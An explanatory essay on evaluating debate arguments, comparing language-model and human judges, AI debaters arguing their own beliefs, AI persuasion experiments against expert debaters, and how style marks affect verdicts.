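Researchers can learn more about individual judges when many people rate the same speech separately. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) reuses ratings that an earlier project collected to evaluate Project Debater, IBM's system for debating people. The data cover 631 speeches on 76 topics, averaging 614 words per speech. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, which the raters judged from transcripts. Six automated methods produced the rest, some by joining arguments that people had written.

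Fifteen experienced raters scored each speech from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech in support of the topic. The project used control speeches to identify unreliable raters. A single score combines argument, organization and style, so you can't tell from a 4 which of these the rater liked.

To measure agreement, Sternlicht and colleagues took pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches and calculated a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. They then replaced one person in each pair with a language model. Some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and Qwen-72B agreed with people more than they agreed with one another.

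That doesn't make Qwen-72B a better judge than a person. If two raters measure the same quality, each with a reliability of 0.5, their scores correlate at 0.5. A third judge who measured that quality without noise would correlate at about 0.71 with each rater. A consistent judge can therefore agree with each rater more than the raters agree with each other, even if all three share a bias.

Among 23 models, the larger ones generally ranked the speeches more like the average human rater did. But strong models also gave lower scores, mostly to computer-written speeches. Qwen-72B gave human speeches an average of about 4, much as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

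Adding a fixed number of points to every Qwen-72B score wouldn't remove this difference, because the model was strict about some kinds of speech and not others. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models may separate good and bad speeches more decisively, and that using several human raters smooths out extreme scores. Averaging the raters' scores does make the scores of individual speeches less extreme, but it doesn't change the average for a group of speeches, so it can't explain the gap for GPT-2.

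It isn't clear whether the people's scores or the models' scores were better. People may have been too generous to fluent speeches with weak arguments, or the models may have lowered scores too much for signs of computer writing.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. All five model judges preferred these to the speeches by human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so this doesn't show that human judges would prefer them. The human speeches were also transcripts of people talking, which may have made them look less polished than text GPT-4.1 had composed as writing.

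### Models arguing about moral dilemmas

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four language models debate moral dilemmas and disputed questions that have no correct answer, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, chose the winners, and no human judges took part. Some of the researchers later tested human panels.

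The researchers asked each debater for its opinion on 300 questions, five times each, and then asked again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers. They call these answers the models' beliefs, but acknowledge that this is a fairly weak way to measure beliefs.

In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's latest argument before replying. In sequential debates, the second debater saw the first one's argument each time and had the last word. The second debater won significantly more often than chance in five of the six model pairings.

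Carro and colleagues describe the second debater's advantage as a bias in the judge. But the second debater had an extra chance to reply, so some of its wins may have been deserved. It may also have had the easier side. Before each sequential debate, one model read a description of a judge who disagreed with it and then chose which answer to defend. Models often switched sides to suit that judge, but the real judge didn't have the personality described. If the model that chose also spoke first, it would often have been defending an answer that the debaters, and perhaps the judge, found less convincing.

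The side a debater argued clearly affected the verdict. Across repeated sequential debates on the same question, the judge gave the same answer 85.9% of the time on average, even though the debaters and their arguments changed. The human judges of the detective-story debates seemed to favor the first speaker instead, but the stories themselves may have caused that difference.

Debaters also won more often when they argued for what they believed. The researchers see this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another explanation is that the judge, a language model trained in a broadly similar way, already shared the debaters' beliefs. The judge consistently preferred one answer to each question, which fits this explanation well.

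In a second test, the researchers took arguments that the same model had made for and against its own belief on each question, and had GPT-5-chat compare them in pairs on relevance, clarity, evidence and how much they attacked the opponent. GPT-5-chat tended to prefer the arguments that went against the model's belief, especially for clarity and relevance.

So the arguments that GPT-5-chat rated higher were on the side that won less often. These results are compatible. For example, a model that favors keeping promises might have to argue for breaking one, and it might explain its case carefully and give several examples because the case needs more defending. GPT-5-chat could rate the argument higher for its clarity and examples, while Claude 3.5 Haiku still decided against that side. The two judges also had different tasks, since GPT-5-chat compared single arguments and Claude 3.5 Haiku decided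 whole debates.

### Winning a debate and changing a mind

A researcher can avoid asking for a verdict by measuring people's opinions before and after they hear an argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this in experiments on British policy, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or a language model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

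The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than the control conversations did. The language models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1).

A shift in opinion can differ from a verdict. Someone whose support for free buses rises from 20 to 40 out of 100 still opposes the policy, while someone who moves only from 48 to 52 has changed sides. A judge at WUDC might award either debate to the opposition, because the judge compares the two cases rather than reporting how their own opinion changed.

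The persuaders also had no opponents. Each participant heard from only one persuader, much as a judge does in consultancy, so the results don't show whether the models would beat the champions in a debate. The champions had trained to give speeches against opponents, but here they had to type short messages to strangers.

Much of the models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching that included practice against the models. The models still led by 4.1 points, but the lead disappeared when the researchers restricted the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

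The restriction also cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These figures suggest that accuracy added little, but they don't prove that extra claims changed people's minds, because the restriction also changed the length and speed of the replies. Participants who received a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think that their partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

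WUDC tells judges that the number of arguments a speaker makes doesn't matter in itself. If ordinary people respond to the number of claims, a debater who follows the tournament's standard may persuade them less than one who floods them with facts. Opinion change would then be a poor measure of argument quality, although it is a good measure of influence.

The influence mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A persuader who changes people's views during a conversation may therefore have little lasting effect on them.

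### Should style count?

Some people think style should count because it is part of arguing well. A speaker who presents strong evidence so badly that nobody can follow it hasn't made a good case. Expression can also show why a fact matters, which often decides a debate about values. WUDC takes this view, but counts style only when it helps convey a reason.

Some prefer to score style separately from evidence and reasoning, so that anyone can see what earned the points. At the World Schools Debating Championships, judges give each main speech up to 40 points for style, 40 for content and 20 for strategy. An average speech gets 28, 28 and 14, for a total of 70.

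Separate marks don't keep style out of the result if the judge adds them together. Suppose Maya opposes free buses. She cites a survey in which people who had stopped taking the bus blamed long waits more often than fares, and argues that the city should pay for more frequent buses instead. Her argument is sound, but she reads it in a flat voice and leaves her conclusion until the end. Tom supports free buses. He describes a cleaner who walks home for an hour because she can't afford the fare, and he speaks beautifully. He doesn't show how many people are in her position, and he never answers Maya's point about waiting times. With invented marks, a judge might score them like this:

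| | Style (out of 40) | Content (out of 40) | Strategy (out of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 26 | 30 | 14 | 70 |
| Tom | 31 | 27 | 14 | 72 |

If style counts towards the total, Tom wins by 72 to 70. If the judge reports style separately and decides the debate on content and strategy, Maya wins by 44 to 41. Tom leads by five points on style and Maya by three on content and strategy combined, so Tom wins whenever a style point is worth more than 0.6 of a point for content or strategy.

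A WUDC judge would probably choose Maya too, even though WUDC counts style. Tom's story helps explain why fares matter, but it can't supply the missing evidence or answer her argument. The WUDC rule is therefore stricter about empty style than a system that adds up the marks, where polished delivery can make up for a weak case. But the judge has to notice when style no longer supports a reason, and the final ranking doesn't show whether the judge did.

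Separate marks are easier to check, but they may not be independent. In the experiments with planted errors, raters who scored qualities separately still let one quality affect their score for another, so Tom's delivery might raise his mark for content. WSDC also tells judges to make a holistic decision about which side persuaded them by reasoned argument. A judge who has already decided that Tom won could adjust the marks to match.

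The total score suits a debating prize, where Tom's delivery is part of the performance. A city council deciding whether to make buses free should care more about Maya's survey. Anyone who trains a language model on debate verdicts should likewise put content first.

To make the content mark more independent, one group of judges could score plain written versions of the speeches while another scored the style of the originals. But whoever prepares the plain version of Maya's speech might move her conclusion to the beginning, which would fix one of the faults that had lowered her style mark.
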